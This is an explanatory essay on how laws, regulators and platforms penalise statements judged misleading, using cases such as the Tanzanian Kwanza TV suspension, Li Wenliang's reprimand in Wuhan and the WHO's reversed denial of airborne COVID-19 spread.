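# When correct early warnings look like misinformation under accuracy rules

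## Accuracy rules and the errors they make

An accuracy rule is any law, professional code or platform policy that penalises, labels or removes statements because an authority judges them false or misleading. Governments, medical regulators and social media companies used such rules during the COVID-19 pandemic, and US lawmakers have since written related rules for AI companies' statements about catastrophic risk. When evidence is still arriving, an accuracy rule can penalise a statement that later proves right.

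In July 2020, the Tanzanian broadcaster Kwanza Online TV reposted on Instagram a US embassy health alert that called the country's COVID-19 risk "elevated" and noted that the government had released no national totals since 29 April. President John Magufuli had declared Tanzania free of the virus a month before. Within a week of the repost, the Tanzania Communications Regulatory Authority suspended the broadcaster for eleven months over misleading content, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Tanzania bans Kwanza Online TV for 11 months* (2020). Magufuli died the following March. In May 2021, when the suspension had about three weeks left if it ran its full term, the chairman of his successor's expert committee told her that two waves had hit the country hard, according to the government's own account in the Tanzanian Embassy in Israel's *Experts advise on voluntary COVID-19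 vaccination*. The committee also urged the government to publish accurate statistics, as Reuters reported in *Tanzanian experts say COVID-19 vaccines safe, recommend joining COVAX* (2021). Two waves do not establish the level of risk in one week of July 2020, but they fit the embassy's alert far better than the president's declaration.

### The parts of an accuracy rule

Every accuracy rule has seven parts, whether or not its drafters thought about each one.

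| Part | What it settles | In the Kwanza case |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the rule binds | Who can face a penalty | Holders of a broadcasting or online content licence |
| Which statements count | The subject and kind of statement | False news, and content that breaches professional ethics or national unity |
| Benchmark | What the judge compares the statement with | What the government would confirm |
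| Moment of truth | Which date's evidence matters | The days after the post |
| Sanction | What happens to the speaker or the statement | Eleven months off the air |
| Exceptions | Which speakers or statements go free | None for reposting an embassy's alert |
| Route to correction | How a mistaken verdict gets undone | Appeal to the Fair Competition Tribunal |

The error here came mostly from using government confirmation as the benchmark. John Daffa, the regulator's director of licensing, told the Committee to Protect Journalists that Kwanza had given false information "without verifying that information from the Government". But the government had stopped publishing new counts. Tanzania's official total had stood at 509 cases and 21 deaths since May 2020, a silence that the WHO called very concerning, according to Devex's *Tanzania committee recommends joining COVAX, reporting COVID-19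 cases*. Nobody could have verified the alert in the way the regulator demanded. The regulator's other grounds had little to do with truth. In The Citizen's *Kwanza Online TV to appeal the 11-month suspension* (2020), an official complains that the story lacked balance and could cause panic, slow down business and put off tourists.

Challenging a suspension also took longer than serving it. The same regulator had suspended Kwanza for six months in September 2019, again over allegedly misleading information. That suspension ended in March 2020, and Kwanza was still contesting it in court in July.

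A more careful benchmark is the evidence instead of an official's word. The US health department's *Surgeon General's Advisory on Building a Healthy Information Environment* defines misinformation as information that is false, inaccurate or misleading by the best available evidence at the time. The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) uses a similar definition, covering claims "inconsistent with the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time". In practice, most experts or the responsible agency usually decide where the weight of evidence lies. The benchmark then becomes a consensus test, under which a statement is false if it contradicts their view. A rule can avoid the scientific question altogether by comparing a company's public statement with its own internal records.

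The National Academies committee's definition of misinformation judges a claim against the weight of evidence "at the time". Those words protect a speaker who repeated the accepted view and whom later evidence contradicted, but they count against an early dissenter who was right. Under the definition, her claim was misinformation until the accepted view changed. The committee accepts that what counts as misinformation can change in this way. It adds that consensus partly reflects power, because agencies and journals have resources and platforms that dissenters often lack. The committee wrote the definition for researchers and deliberately left out the speaker's intent, so a legislature that copied it into a penal law would be using it for a purpose it was not written for.

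How an accuracy rule treats honest speakers depends on its exceptions. Sunstein (2022), in *Does the First Amendment Protect Falsehoods*, divides people who say something false into the lying, the reckless, the negligent and the reasonable but mistaken. A knowledge requirement, under which the speaker must have known that the statement was false, exposes only the liars. A good-faith exception protects only those who spoke honestly and reasonably in the circumstances, so it also exposes the careless. Both depend on someone judging the speaker's state of mind correctly. The chief worry in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, is that juries will wrongly infer from a plainly false statement that the speaker knew it was false.

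Sanctions under accuracy rules range from prison terms to labels on posts. *Covid-19*, a BMJ news article by Dyer from September 2020, reports that doctors in Turkey who doubted official COVID-19 figures faced a law against spreading panic that carries up to four years in prison. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) lists labels, reduced circulation, loss of advertising income and limits on sharing among platforms' options between leaving a post up and taking it down. Douek argues that the procedure should match the penalty, so that attaching an information link to every post about 5G needs fewer safeguards than removing someone's account.

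### False, misleading, unsupported and contested statements

Accuracy rules often fail to distinguish four kinds of statement. A false statement gets the facts wrong. A misleading statement gives a false impression, even if every sentence in it is literally true. An unsupported statement may be true, but nobody has confirmed it yet. A contested statement is one on which informed people disagree, with evidence on more than one side.

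A 2022 Washington Post headline was accurate but misleading. It said that vaccinated people now made up a majority of COVID deaths, which was true because most of the people at highest risk had been vaccinated. Opponents of vaccination shared the headline as evidence that the vaccines did not work, and the Post later changed it. The National Academies committee concludes from cases like this that whether a statement misleads depends on who reads it. Officials therefore need evidence that a statement misled people, not just a hunch that it might, before finding it misleading.

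Twitter tried to separate some of these kinds in May 2020. Its policy, as quoted in The Independent's *Twitter will hide 'misleading' coronavirus tweets with warnings*, had one class for claims that experts such as public health authorities had confirmed to be false or misleading, another for disputed claims, whose accuracy was "contested or unknown", and a third for claims that were unconfirmed when shared. Twitter left unconfirmed claims alone but could put labels or warnings on disputed ones, The Express Tribune reported. But a claim whose accuracy is unknown is hard to distinguish from one that nobody has confirmed, so whether a tweet got a label could depend on which category a moderator chose.

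*Alignment Inertia* (2026), a study of whether AI models acting as moderators follow the policy they are given, uses two policies for health claims that its dataset labels false, unproven, mixed or true. The permissive policy removes only false claims. The strict one also removes unproven and mixed claims, and includes the instruction "When in doubt, remove." Both leave true claims up, but the dataset already records which claims are true. In an outbreak, a true warning usually first appears as an unproven claim, so the strict policy would remove it and the permissive one would leave it up.

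Governments still penalise statements for being unsupported. In April 2026 the regulator that had suspended Kwanza took another Tanzanian outlet, Jambo TV, off the air for 90 days. The offence was "unverified" and "misleading" content about the findings of an inquiry into killings during election protests, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Tanzania suspends Jambo TV for querying inquiry into post-election killings* (2026).

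### Wrongful penalties and missed falsehoods

Set the truth of a statement against what the rule does to it, and there are four outcomes.

| | The rule penalises it | The rule leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| **True statement** | Wrongful penalty | Correct |
| **False statement** | Correct | Missed falsehood |

The Tanzanian regulator made both errors in one summer. It imposed a penalty over the embassy's alert, and its rules did not cover the president's announcement that the virus had gone.

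An accuracy rule makes an error whether it allows or penalises an honest mistake. If someone interprets the available evidence reasonably but turns out to be wrong, allowing the statement lets a falsehood through. Penalising it is also an error, because the speaker did what speakers should do. A wrongful penalty is therefore a sanction on a statement that was either true or a reasonable reading of the evidence when the speaker made it. The rule's drafters have to decide which error they mind less.

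Douek makes the same point about whole systems. Facebook acted on more than 105 million pieces of content in the last quarter of 2020, excluding spam and fake accounts, and at that volume even a small error rate means thousands of mistakes a day. She concludes that a moderation system cannot get every decision right, so its designers should plan for error and choose which way it errs. Regulators have tended to make that choice by default. *Why there is no due process online* (2019), a post on a constitutional law blog, argues that they press platforms hard to find and remove more bad content faster, but leave wrongful removals to individual complaints afterwards, which the platforms can overrule.

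Wrongful penalties also silence people who were never penalised. Sunstein (2020), in *Falsehoods and the First Amendment*, observes that people hold most beliefs with 51 to 95 per cent confidence, and that if falsehood carries a penalty, they may keep quiet unless they are practically certain. Almost all early warnings are made with that partial confidence. Turkish authorities charged a doctor, Özgür Deniz Değer, after he questioned the official death toll among health workers. They dropped the charge within two months, but he told *Science* that he now censors himself (Pulitzer Center, *Turkish Scientists and Physicians Face Criminal Investigations After Criticizing COVID-19 Policies*, 2020).

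Sunstein rightly does not think this settles the matter. Laws against perjury presumably deter a few truthful witnesses, yet nobody proposes to repeal them. Judging a rule requires knowing how much true and false speech it suppresses, and how much harm each would have done. Nobody has measured this for most accuracy rules.

### Being right and being justified

A warning that comes true may still have been a bad warning. Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at an Italian physics laboratory, believed that rising radon emissions foretold earthquakes. In March 2009 he sent vans with loudspeakers around Abruzzo to tell people to evacuate, and he named 29 March as the date, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Man with the Van*. Nothing happened that day. Officials made him take his findings off the internet and stop the broadcasts. On 6 April an earthquake struck the city of L'Aquila and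 killed 308 people.

News reports presented Giuliani as a scientist whom the state had muzzled. The seismologists in Scientific American's *Did a Technician Accurately Forecast the L'Aquila Earthquake* called his forecast a lucky guess at best. Rainfall and changes in air pressure also release radon, so his radon-based method produces too many false alarms to act on. Physics World reports that the gagging order was a response to an earlier false alarm for an area to the south-east, and that on 5 April Giuliani became convinced a large earthquake was hours away but could only telephone friends and colleagues. The order therefore also suppressed a warning that came true.

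Sound reasoning can also produce a wrong prediction. In 1983 the US Geological Survey noticed that earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck Parkfield, California, roughly every 30 years, and after studying the fault it predicted another between 1988 and 1993. The earthquake came in 2004. A rule that judged warnings by outcome would clear Giuliani's last warning and penalise the Survey. A rule that judged them by the quality of their reasoning would do the reverse, and reasoning is all that speakers can assess when they decide whether to issue a warning.

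### What "later revised" can mean

When an authority changes its position, the change can mean three different things, although the authority's critics tend to claim vindication. It can show that the penalised statement was true. It can move the statement from false to undecided, withdrawing the earlier verdict without replacing it. Or the official position can change while the dispute continues.

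Two of these come from Turkey. In August 2020 the Turkish Medical Association said that confirmed cases exceeded the official figures, and the health ministry denied it. In November the minister announced 28,351 new cases in a day, of which only 6,814 involved symptoms. The ministry had left symptom-free cases out of its totals since July, and the previous record on that narrower count was 7,381, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Turkey Announces Asymptomatic Coronavirus Case Numbers for First Time since July*. The announcement showed that the association had been right. A claim by Kayıhan Pala, a public health professor, is harder to judge. In April he told a local website that infections and deaths far exceeded the reported numbers, and the provincial governor accused him of "misinforming the public". After months of inquiry his university concluded that he had acted within his duty, according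 to the Pulitzer Center account. The university cleared Pala without testing his figures, and the November correction concerns a way of counting that began after he spoke, so whether his claim was true is still an open question.

The debate over when to begin breast cancer screening is an example of the third possibility. A US expert panel settled on age 40 in 2024, after decades in which others had argued for 50. According to the National Academies committee, the data support either age because the two sides disagree about how to weigh false alarms against missed cancers. One side has accused the other in print of misinformation, but the change in advice did not show that anyone had lied. Evidence can also turn against dissenters, as it did when trials showed that hydroxychloroquine did not work against COVID-19. Pandemic disputes include all of these patterns, so counting every official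 change of mind as a vindication of dissenters would exaggerate how often accuracy rules made errors.

### Warnings and reassurances

Most of these speakers said that things were worse than the authorities admitted, but a rule can also wrongly penalise people for an unpopular assessment that a danger is small. This problem also arose in L'Aquila. *Earthquake-Rocked Italian City to Seismologists* (Calamia, 2010) reported that in June 2010 prosecutors there were investigating seven experts and considering manslaughter charges, on the grounds that the experts had told residents there was no need to evacuate. A court convicted all seven in 2012, and an appeal court cleared six of them two years later. The case was brought under negligence law, which is not strictly an accuracy rule, but it punished people for what they had said. Their reassurance proved terribly wrong. It is harder to say whether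 it was unjustified, since no method could then predict when an earthquake would happen, though that ignorance was a better reason to tell residents that nobody knew than to tell them to stay.

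## The Wuhan doctors reprimanded for spreading rumours

In late December 2019, several hospitals in Wuhan were treating patients with unexplained pneumonia. On 27 December one hospital reported three cases to the district disease control centre, and two days later it reported four more, all from the Huanan seafood market. On the afternoon of 30 December the city health commission sent hospitals an urgent internal notice asking them to report cases, and someone posted it online within twelve minutes. This chronology comes from an inquiry by the National Supervisory Commission, China's top anti-corruption agency. The state news agency published the findings in full (Xinhua, 2020).

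At about 5.30 that evening a colleague sent some information to Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital. At 5.43 Li told a group of his former medical school classmates on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, that there were seven confirmed cases of SARS from the Huanan market and that the patients were in isolation in his hospital's emergency department. SARS, or severe acute respiratory syndrome, is a coronavirus disease that killed nearly 800 people in an epidemic that began in 2002. Li attached an 11-second video of a lung scan and a picture of a laboratory result with the words "SARS coronavirus" next to "high confidence" and "positive". Ai Fen, the head of the emergency department, had circled the word SARS on the result and sent it to a doctor elsewhere in the city, and it had passed from doctor to doctor until it reached Li.

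At 6.42 Li posted again, writing that according to the latest news the patients had a coronavirus infection and the type of virus was still being worked out. He asked his classmates not to pass this on, but to tell their families to take care. Screenshots spread anyway. Other doctors sent similar messages that evening. Liu Wen, of the Wuhan Red Cross Hospital, told colleagues that SARS was "basically confirmed", and Xie Linka, a cancer doctor, asked her colleagues to stay away from the market.

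### The notice and the letter

The next morning, 31 December, managers at Li's hospital called him in and had him write a statement about what he had done. At 1.38 that afternoon, the city health commission announced 27 cases of viral pneumonia. It said its investigation had so far found no clear person-to-person transmission and no infected medical staff.

On 1 January 2020 the Wuhan police announced that they had summoned eight people for publishing and forwarding false information "without verification", according to Radio Free Asia's *Police in China's Wuhan Move to Quash 'Rumors' About Virus Outbreak*. The police did not name the eight or say what they had posted. Accounts usually include Li Wenliang among them, but the police did not question him until two days after the announcement, so he may not have been one of the eight.

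Li went to a police station with a colleague on 3 January and signed a letter there. Human Rights in China's *Wuhan Police's Reprimand Coronavirus Whistleblower Dr. Li Wenliang* gives the letter in English. In it, the police declared his statement about seven SARS cases untrue, told him that his behaviour "seriously disrupts social order", and warned that the law would punish him if he carried on. He wrote "Yes" under the question of whether he could stop and "Understood" under the question of whether he understood, and put a fingerprint on each answer. The letter covers only his first message, not the correction he had posted an hour later.

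Li was free to go about an hour after he arrived. China Daily's *Sixteen COVID-19 rumors about China (Part One)* (2020), a government rebuttal, denies that China arrested any doctor for whistle-blowing. The denial is accurate for Li, though some accounts wrongly say he was detained.

### The provision on rumours

The letter accuses Li of breaking the Public Security Administration Punishments Law, under which police can punish minor offences without a trial. It cites no article, but the Library of Congress' *FALQs* (2020) identifies article 25 as the relevant one. At the time, the article prohibited "intentionally disturbing the public order" by spreading rumours or making false reports about epidemics, among other things. The maximum penalty was ten days' detention and a fine. Under the criminal law, spreading false information that seriously disturbed social order was punishable by up to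 seven years in prison.

Article 25 therefore required intent to cause a disturbance as well as a false statement. A Chinese law professor argued that Li's alert was not a rumour, even if it was not exactly accurate, and that he did not intend to spread one. The police alleged disruption in their letter but did not address intent. The provision protected honest speakers on paper, but the officers who applied it also decided whether a speaker had the required intent, and they seem not to have considered this in Li's case.

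The reprimand had a doubtful legal basis. The law allowed four penalties (warnings, fines, detention and loss of a licence) and required a formal procedure for imposing them. Reprimands were not among the four, and the police later relied on this to insist that they had only "educated and criticized" the eight people and had not punished them. Anyone could challenge a penalty through administrative review or in court, but the Supreme People's Court appeared to have held in other cases that a police reprimand was not a penalty and so could not be challenged.

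### What literal accuracy demanded and what a colleague needed

The police had a point about the word SARS, because none of the patients had the disease. On 7 January the authorities identified the virus as a new coronavirus, related to but distinct from the one that caused SARS. A single screening result would not have confirmed seven cases even if it had been right. The name was also frightening. Global Voices' *In preparation for the Lunar New Year mass migration, China finally gets* (2020) shows that China's disease control centre later published an infographic stressing that the new virus was not SARS.

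A strictly accurate message would have told classmates that several people linked to the market had an unexplained pneumonia, that a laboratory screen had flagged SARS coronavirus with high confidence, and that nobody had yet confirmed the type of coronavirus. A doctor who read it would have worn a mask, isolated patients with fever and avoided the market, just as a reader of Li's messages would have. Those decisions depended much more on the presence of a dangerous coronavirus in the city's hospitals than on its exact type.

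On 31 December 2019, Luo Yi-jun, then deputy director of Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control, came across a repost of Li's warning and judged it credible. It led him to start precautions against the outbreak, even though it named the wrong disease. He publicly thanked Li in April 2020.

The official announcement of 31 December gave a more accurate number of cases than Li's message and did not name the wrong disease, but it was worse on how the disease spread, which mattered most to hospital staff. It said investigators had found no clear person-to-person transmission, which may have been literally true but gave doctors a reason to relax. On 6 January Li treated an 82-year-old eye patient who developed a fever the next day and later tested positive. Li had a fever by 10 January, and he died of COVID-19 on 7 February, aged 34.

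Li's first message was thus justified without being literally right, which makes the reprimand a wrongful penalty whatever the virus turned out to be.

### The court commentary

On 28 January, while Li was in intensive care, the Supreme People's Court published an article on its social media account criticising the police. AFP's *China’s top court rebukes police for virus ‘rumour’ crackdown* (2020) identifies the writer as Tang Xinghua, a judge. Tang wrote that if the public had believed the "rumour", people might have worn masks, disinfected and avoided the wildlife market, which might have been a good thing. Tang also wrote that punishing every statement that is not wholly accurate is "neither legally necessary nor technically possible", as translated in South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus ‘rumour’ crackdown by Wuhan police slammed by China’s top court*.

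In passages translated by Quartz, Tang proposed that the authorities tolerate false information when it is basically true, when the people spreading it have no malicious intent, and when it has caused no serious harm. An officer could not have applied the first condition on 3 January, because it became clear only later whether the message was basically true. But the officer could have asked about malice and harm that afternoon, and the request not to pass the message on was visible in the group chat.

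The article was a commentary with no binding force, and Tang conceded that the courts had no say over punishments by local police. The next day, the police responded that it had been false to call the illness SARS. Guobin Yang, who studies Chinese media at the University of Pennsylvania, thought the court's intervention had reaffirmed the ban on rumours but let the police decide what counted as a rumour, according to Penn Today's *How the coronavirus has tested China’s system of information control*.

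Some of the rumours that such a ban could catch were false. Abacus' *China is arresting people for coronavirus fake news* (2020) describes WeChat messages recommending vinegar against the virus and rumours of disinfectant sprayed from the air. *Courts step up fight against outbreak-related crime* (Cao, 2020) reports that on 28 February a Beijing court jailed a man for eight months for making up information about the virus's transmission. Tang's test would still have allowed that jail term. Much more troubling, it would also have allowed the punishment of people who "recklessly" cast aspersions on the national government's handling of epidemics, which Tang wanted to continue.

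### The commission's findings

The National Supervisory Commission announced its inquiry on the day Li died, after widespread public grief and anger, and published its findings on 19 March. The investigators concluded that Li had not intended to disturb public order. They also said that he had forwarded the information without checking it and that parts of it, which they did not list, did not fully match the facts. They acknowledged, however, that the authorities and experts had not yet diagnosed the disease. They said his messages had nonetheless helped draw attention to the epidemic and strengthen the response.

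The investigators called the letter improper and the procedure irregular, and advised the Wuhan authorities to have it revoked and to discipline those responsible. The police withdrew it and apologised within hours, as Sixth Tone's *Wuhan Police Apologize for Punishing Coronavirus Whistleblower* (2020) reported. According to Taiwan News, a deputy station chief received a demerit and the officer who had dealt with Li received an admonition. The correction came eleven weeks after the letter and six weeks after Li's death. It applied only to his letter, not to the eight people in the notice of 1 January.

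China Media Project's *Reclaiming Doctor Li* (2020) criticises the commission for calling the police conduct improper and irregular but otherwise avoiding the central question. The criticism is fair, because the commission based the withdrawal on Li's good intentions and on faulty paperwork, and never decided whether police may reprimand someone for an unverified warning that is partly wrong. The same day, in a published interview, the commission's lead investigator accused "hostile forces" of presenting Li as an opponent of the system. The Lancet's obituary, *Li Wenliang* (2020), quotes Li as telling the Chinese magazine Caixin that "a healthy society should not have just one voice".

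### What is known about delay

The mayor of Wuhan, Zhou Xianwang, admitted on state television in late January that he had waited for approval from more senior officials before releasing updates. The commission's investigators found slow responses and lax controls among the bodies they examined and left these to a further inquiry. About three weeks passed between the announcement that there was no clear person-to-person transmission and the government expert Zhong Nanshan's statement, which Radio Free Asia reported on 21 January, that such transmission was happening. Wuhan had confirmed 270 cases by then, but an epidemiologist at Imperial College London put the true number above 1,700.

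The idea that the reprimands caused this delay is conjecture. The screenshots were already circulating when the police acted, and the city had announced the outbreak before they questioned Li. The notice about the eight people may well have kept other doctors quiet during the following weeks, when their reports of infected colleagues would have been most valuable, but nobody has measured that effect. One Guangzhou resident, relying on friends' reports, told Radio Free Asia that hardly anyone in Wuhan wore a mask because the government had been deleting news of the virus. This account is plausible, but it concerns censorship in general and does not isolate the effect of the rumour cases.

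The timeline also does not establish what officials knew on 31 December. Critics online accused the authorities of having known about the illness for weeks. The commission's chronology begins with the report of 27 December, four days before the announcement, and does not show whether the health commission already suspected that people were infecting one another. Tang's remark that belief in the rumour might have helped is a reasonable guess about events that did not happen.

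### How the error came about

The police were responsible for public order, so they had a reason to put keeping the city calm ahead of keeping it informed. The press was under similar pressure. A leaked compilation of censorship orders, *瘟疫下中共宣传指令的时间线* ("A timeline of the Chinese Communist Party's propaganda directives during the plague"), contains an instruction of 2 January to follow official information so that untrue reports would not cause panic. An order of 4 January, the day after Li signed his letter, also banned linking the outbreak to the SARS epidemic of 2003. No published document shows that the officers who questioned Li had received such instructions, but the orders show that the authorities regarded the word SARS as dangerous whether or not it was correct.

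The police judged what Li said by whether officials had confirmed it. According to the commission, they relied on the law and on the health commission's announcement of 31 December. That announcement did not mention SARS, so it showed only that Li had gone beyond what officials had confirmed, not that he was wrong. The authorities kept this standard after acknowledging that the virus spread between people. An order of 21 January, republished in China Digital Times' *Minitrue Plus Five* (2025), required the media to report what "authoritative departments" released and to delete rumours. *非官方發布即屬造謠* ("If it isn't official, it's a rumour"; 白, 2020), an article in the advocacy magazine Bitter Winter, reports that in February the city of Nanning dismissed its health chief for sending "untrue" information and did not disclose what the information was.

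Courts in democratic Taiwan mostly chose the same benchmark, so censorship does not fully explain the choice. Lin Chun-yuan, a law scholar at Chung Yuan Christian University, analysed Taiwanese rulings on pandemic rumours and found that judges usually treated what the responsible agency had published as the truth, according to 劉's *【疫情下的不實訊息】 打擊假訊息或限制言論自由?*. Close to 100 per cent of cases brought under the special epidemic laws ended in a penalty. Lin warned that this risked letting the state determine what is true.

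In Wuhan the police also imposed sanctions before the claim had been tested. They had dealt with the eight people by 1 January and with Li by 3 January, and the authorities identified the virus on 7 January. On 3 January the SARS claim was unconfirmed, but the letter called it untrue. The commission's detailed account of the interview does not mention anyone consulting a doctor or the laboratory whose result Li had shared. An officer who normally did office work conducted the interview with an auxiliary, then signed the letter with his own name and that of a colleague who had not been in the room.

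## Reversed official advice on airborne spread and face masks

The Wuhan police called Li Wenliang's claim untrue when health officials had only failed to confirm it, but in the dispute over how COVID-19 spreads, the responsible authority, the World Health Organization (WHO), denied outright that the virus was airborne. On 28 March 2020 WHO published a post headed "FACT CHECK: COVID-19 is NOT airborne", which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *FACT CHECK* (2024) reproduces. In the press version of 29 March, *Coronavirus* (2020), WHO called the message that the virus is airborne "INCORRECT" and asked readers to help stop misinformation. By the end of 2021, WHO described airborne spread as important on its website.

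### Why the route of infection changes the advice

People give off wet particles of many sizes when they talk, cough or sing. Large droplets fall to the floor within seconds, close to the person. Smaller particles, called aerosols, can float for minutes or hours, so they build up in a closed room and other people breathe them in. Infection this way is called airborne transmission.

People can protect themselves from droplets by keeping their distance, washing their hands and cleaning surfaces. Aerosols may still put a person on the far side of the room at risk, so protection from them requires fresh or filtered air, less time indoors and masks that fit closely. Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022) argue in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* that earlier acceptance of airborne spread would have saved much of the time and money spent on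 disinfecting surfaces and putting up plastic screens.

Droplet and airborne spread are both most dangerous at close range, so evidence that distance protects people doesn't show which route is responsible. In an interview for FactCheck.org's *Posts Distort Facts on Coronavirus Air Transmission, Masks*, Linsey Marr, who studies airborne disease at Virginia Tech, compared an infected person to a smoker, since you inhale more the closer you stand.

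The WHO's cut-off between droplets and aerosols made this worse. Its scientific brief *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020) classed anything larger than 5 to 10 micrometres as a respiratory droplet. William Wells, the Harvard engineer who first studied the question rigorously in the 1930s, put the line at about 100 micrometres, because larger droplets reach the ground before they dry. The WHO therefore counted a 50-micrometre particle as a droplet, although by Wells's account it would dry out in the air and could stay there.

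### The denial of March 2020

The WHO's director-general had called the virus airborne on 11 February 2020. He soon took it back, explaining that he had used a military word and meant spread by droplets. *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, a study of infection control science in the pandemic, links the March post to a worldwide shortage of protective equipment, at a time when officials in newly affected countries were wearing scarce hazmat suits to inspect outbreaks.

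The WHO's scientific brief, first published the day before the post, was more careful. The WHO described droplets and contact as the primary routes, but accepted that airborne spread might be possible during hospital procedures such as intubation and called for more studies of air samples, according to VERA Files' *FACT CHECK* (2020). Its main evidence was an analysis of more than 75,400 cases in China that had found no airborne spread. This evidence was fairly weak, because people who inhale a floating virus usually catch it from someone nearby.

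Chinese authorities had already reported that aerosol transmission was possible in closed spaces after long exposure, as M3 India noted that month. On 17 March the New England Journal of Medicine had published an experiment in which the virus stayed viable in aerosols for three hours. This evidence did not prove that people were catching the virus that way, but it made a flat denial hard to justify.

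### The Skagit Valley choir

On 10 March 2020, 61 people attended a choir practice in Skagit Valley, Washington state, and sang for two and a half hours. Of these, 53 became cases, 33 confirmed and 20 probable, and two died. *Measures against COVID‐19 concerning Summer Indoor Environment in Japan* gives the attack rate, the share of exposed people who caught the disease, as 53.3 per cent for confirmed cases and 86.7 per cent for all cases. Both rates exclude the singer who brought the virus, so the higher one is 52 of the other 60 people.

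The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first attributed the choir outbreak to droplets and shared surfaces, and said singing had increased the spread. Modellers later concluded that too few singers had been near the first patient or touched the same objects for those routes to explain the outbreak. *Transmission of Respiratory Viral Diseases to Health Care Workers* summarises their estimate that the patient emitted about 970 quanta an hour.

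A quantum is the dose that gives a person a 63 per cent chance of infection. If singers inhale an average of *n* quanta each, the expected share infected is 1 − e^(−*n*), so an attack rate of 86.7 per cent implies about two quanta each. Because the model assumes that everyone caught the virus from the shared air, it shows that this route can account for the outbreak but cannot rule out a few infections by touch.

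Other outbreaks also suggested airborne spread. In a restaurant in China, the virus reached people at separate tables in a pattern that matched the airflow from the air conditioning. *Analysis of two choir outbreaks acting in concert* compared two Berlin choirs with attack rates of 89 and 24 per cent. The choir with the higher rate had met in a smaller room for at least half an hour longer, and the researchers estimated that the concentration of particles from the first patient was eight times higher there. They put the probability of long-range transmission at 90 per cent in that choir and 16 per cent in the other.

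The Skagit practice took place 18 days before the WHO's post, but the CDC did not publish its investigation until May. The outbreak is therefore a stronger reason to criticise the WHO for keeping its position than for taking it in the first place.

### How the WHO changed its position

In July 2020, 239 scientists in 32 countries, led by Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton, published an open letter urging health agencies to recognise airborne spread. The WHO replied that the evidence was unconvincing, according to *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*, a study of Canadian news coverage. The WHO still replaced its brief on 9 July, and its position kept shifting. This account up to 2021 comes mostly from Jimenez and colleagues.

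| Date | The WHO's position |
|---|---|
| 28 March 2020 | The virus is not airborne, and the contrary message is misinformation |
| July 2020 | Airborne spread is possible but unlikely |
| November 2020 | Ventilation helps to control the virus, with no explanation for the change |
| 30 April 2021 | Transmission through aerosols is important, though the text avoids the word "airborne" |
| December 2021 | Short-range and long-range airborne transmission are both important |
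| April 2024 | New terms replace the division between droplets and aerosols |

The CDC's change of position was just as awkward. In September 2020 it posted a statement on its website accepting airborne transmission, then removed it three days later. On 7 May 2021 it acknowledged that inhaling aerosols was an important way the virus spread. Neither agency publicized its changes with a press conference or a major campaign, so people who had relied on the original denial could easily have missed them.

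In its 2024 report the WHO introduced the term "infectious respiratory particles" for particles of every size, RT Magazine reported. The WHO wrote in the *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology* that scientists in different disciplines had used "airborne" in different ways, which may have caused confusion. This explanation has some merit, since Dylan Morris, a co-author of the March 2020 aerosol experiment, had complained at the time that the word meant different things to scientists and the public. But the WHO had also written that the droplets carrying the virus were "too heavy to hang in the air", a physical claim that clearer terminology would not have corrected.

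### A century of doubt about infected air

Jimenez and colleagues trace the resistance to Charles Chapin, an American public health official. For most of history, people had blamed disease on bad air, but by 1910 researchers had shown that cholera, malaria and childbed fever spread in other ways. Chapin wanted people to take contact infection seriously, but found he could not persuade them while they believed the air was the main danger. He argued that there was no evidence that airborne transmission mattered for most common diseases. He recommended discarding it as a working hypothesis, and his successors treated it as disproved.

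Researchers working with Alexander Langmuir, who later led the CDC's epidemiology branch, reduced crowding in military barracks and saw less illness. They took this as proof of droplet spread, overlooking that aerosols are also most concentrated near the person who breathes them out.

The standard of proof for airborne spread was much higher. To show that tuberculosis spread through the air, Wells and his colleagues piped air from a hospital ward to 150 guinea pigs for two years. About three animals a month caught the disease, while none did in a control group that received the same air disinfected with ultraviolet light. That was in 1962, but specialists did not widely accept measles and chickenpox as airborne until the 1980s.

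Several of the paper's writers, including Marr and Morawska, had been on the losing side of the debate in 2020, so they have a stake in the history they tell. The paper explains why the burden of proof was so lopsided better than it explains what particular officials were thinking in March 2020, and the writers acknowledge that the cost of better masks and ventilation may have played a part. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* offers a more immediate explanation. The expert group that advised the WHO consisted mostly of clinicians with a background in hospital infections, for which handwashing works well, and it engaged little with the laboratory evidence on aerosols.

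### Fact-checkers and the official denial

The WHO could not punish anyone for disagreeing with it, but fact-checkers had a little more power because Facebook acted on their ratings. Once a checker rated a post false, the company showed it to fewer people and attached a warning, then looked for duplicates (Rosen, 2020, *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*). In March 2020 it put warnings on about 40 million posts, based on some 4,000 articles.

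The clearest case of a fact-checker using the WHO's denial as a benchmark comes from the Philippine news site Rappler. In April 2020 it examined a viral graphic claiming that the virus was "confirmed as airborne", that it stayed in the air for eight hours and that everyone had to wear a mask everywhere. Rappler checked only the first claim and rated it false, mainly because the WHO still held that the virus was not airborne. It also mentioned inconclusive studies suggesting that airborne spread was possible. On that evidence the word "confirmed" was wrong, but the claim that the virus was airborne was only unsupported. Facebook's monitoring tool had flagged at least six posts with the graphic. Facebook probably added warnings to them, as was its usual practice, although Rappler does not mention any.

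The American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated the same text false. Putterman (2020), in *Post saying new coronavirus stays in the air for 8 hours*, quoted the WHO's denial but based her verdict more on the post's eight-hour claim and the supposed mask requirement. Her verdict has held up better because the aerosol experiment had found that half of the virus became inactive in a little over an hour, so less than 1 per cent would have remained active after eight. An earlier check by PolitiFact (2020) was less careful. It rated a post false partly because nobody had documented airborne spread, which only justified calling the claim unproven.

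In May 2021 Matthew Knight, a British respiratory physician, tweeted that hotels and restaurants needed better ventilation because "Covid is airborne". According to the limbic (2021), Twitter suspended him for about a week for spreading misleading and potentially harmful information, and rejected his explanation that the evidence supported him. Techdirt's *It's Not Personal* (2021) relays a report that an aerosol scientist had also lost access to an account, and treats the suspension as the kind of mistake that large-scale moderation always produces.

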